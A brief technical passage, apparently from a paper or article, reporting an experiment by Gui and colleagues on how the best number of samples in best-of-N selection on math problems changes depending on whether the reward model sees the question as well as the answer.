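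The best N can change even with what the judge is given as input. Gui and colleagues kept the same 256 answers to each of 500 math problems and changed only the input to a reward model. Accuracy peaked at N = 64 when the model was given both the question and the answer. With only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6 points by N = 256.
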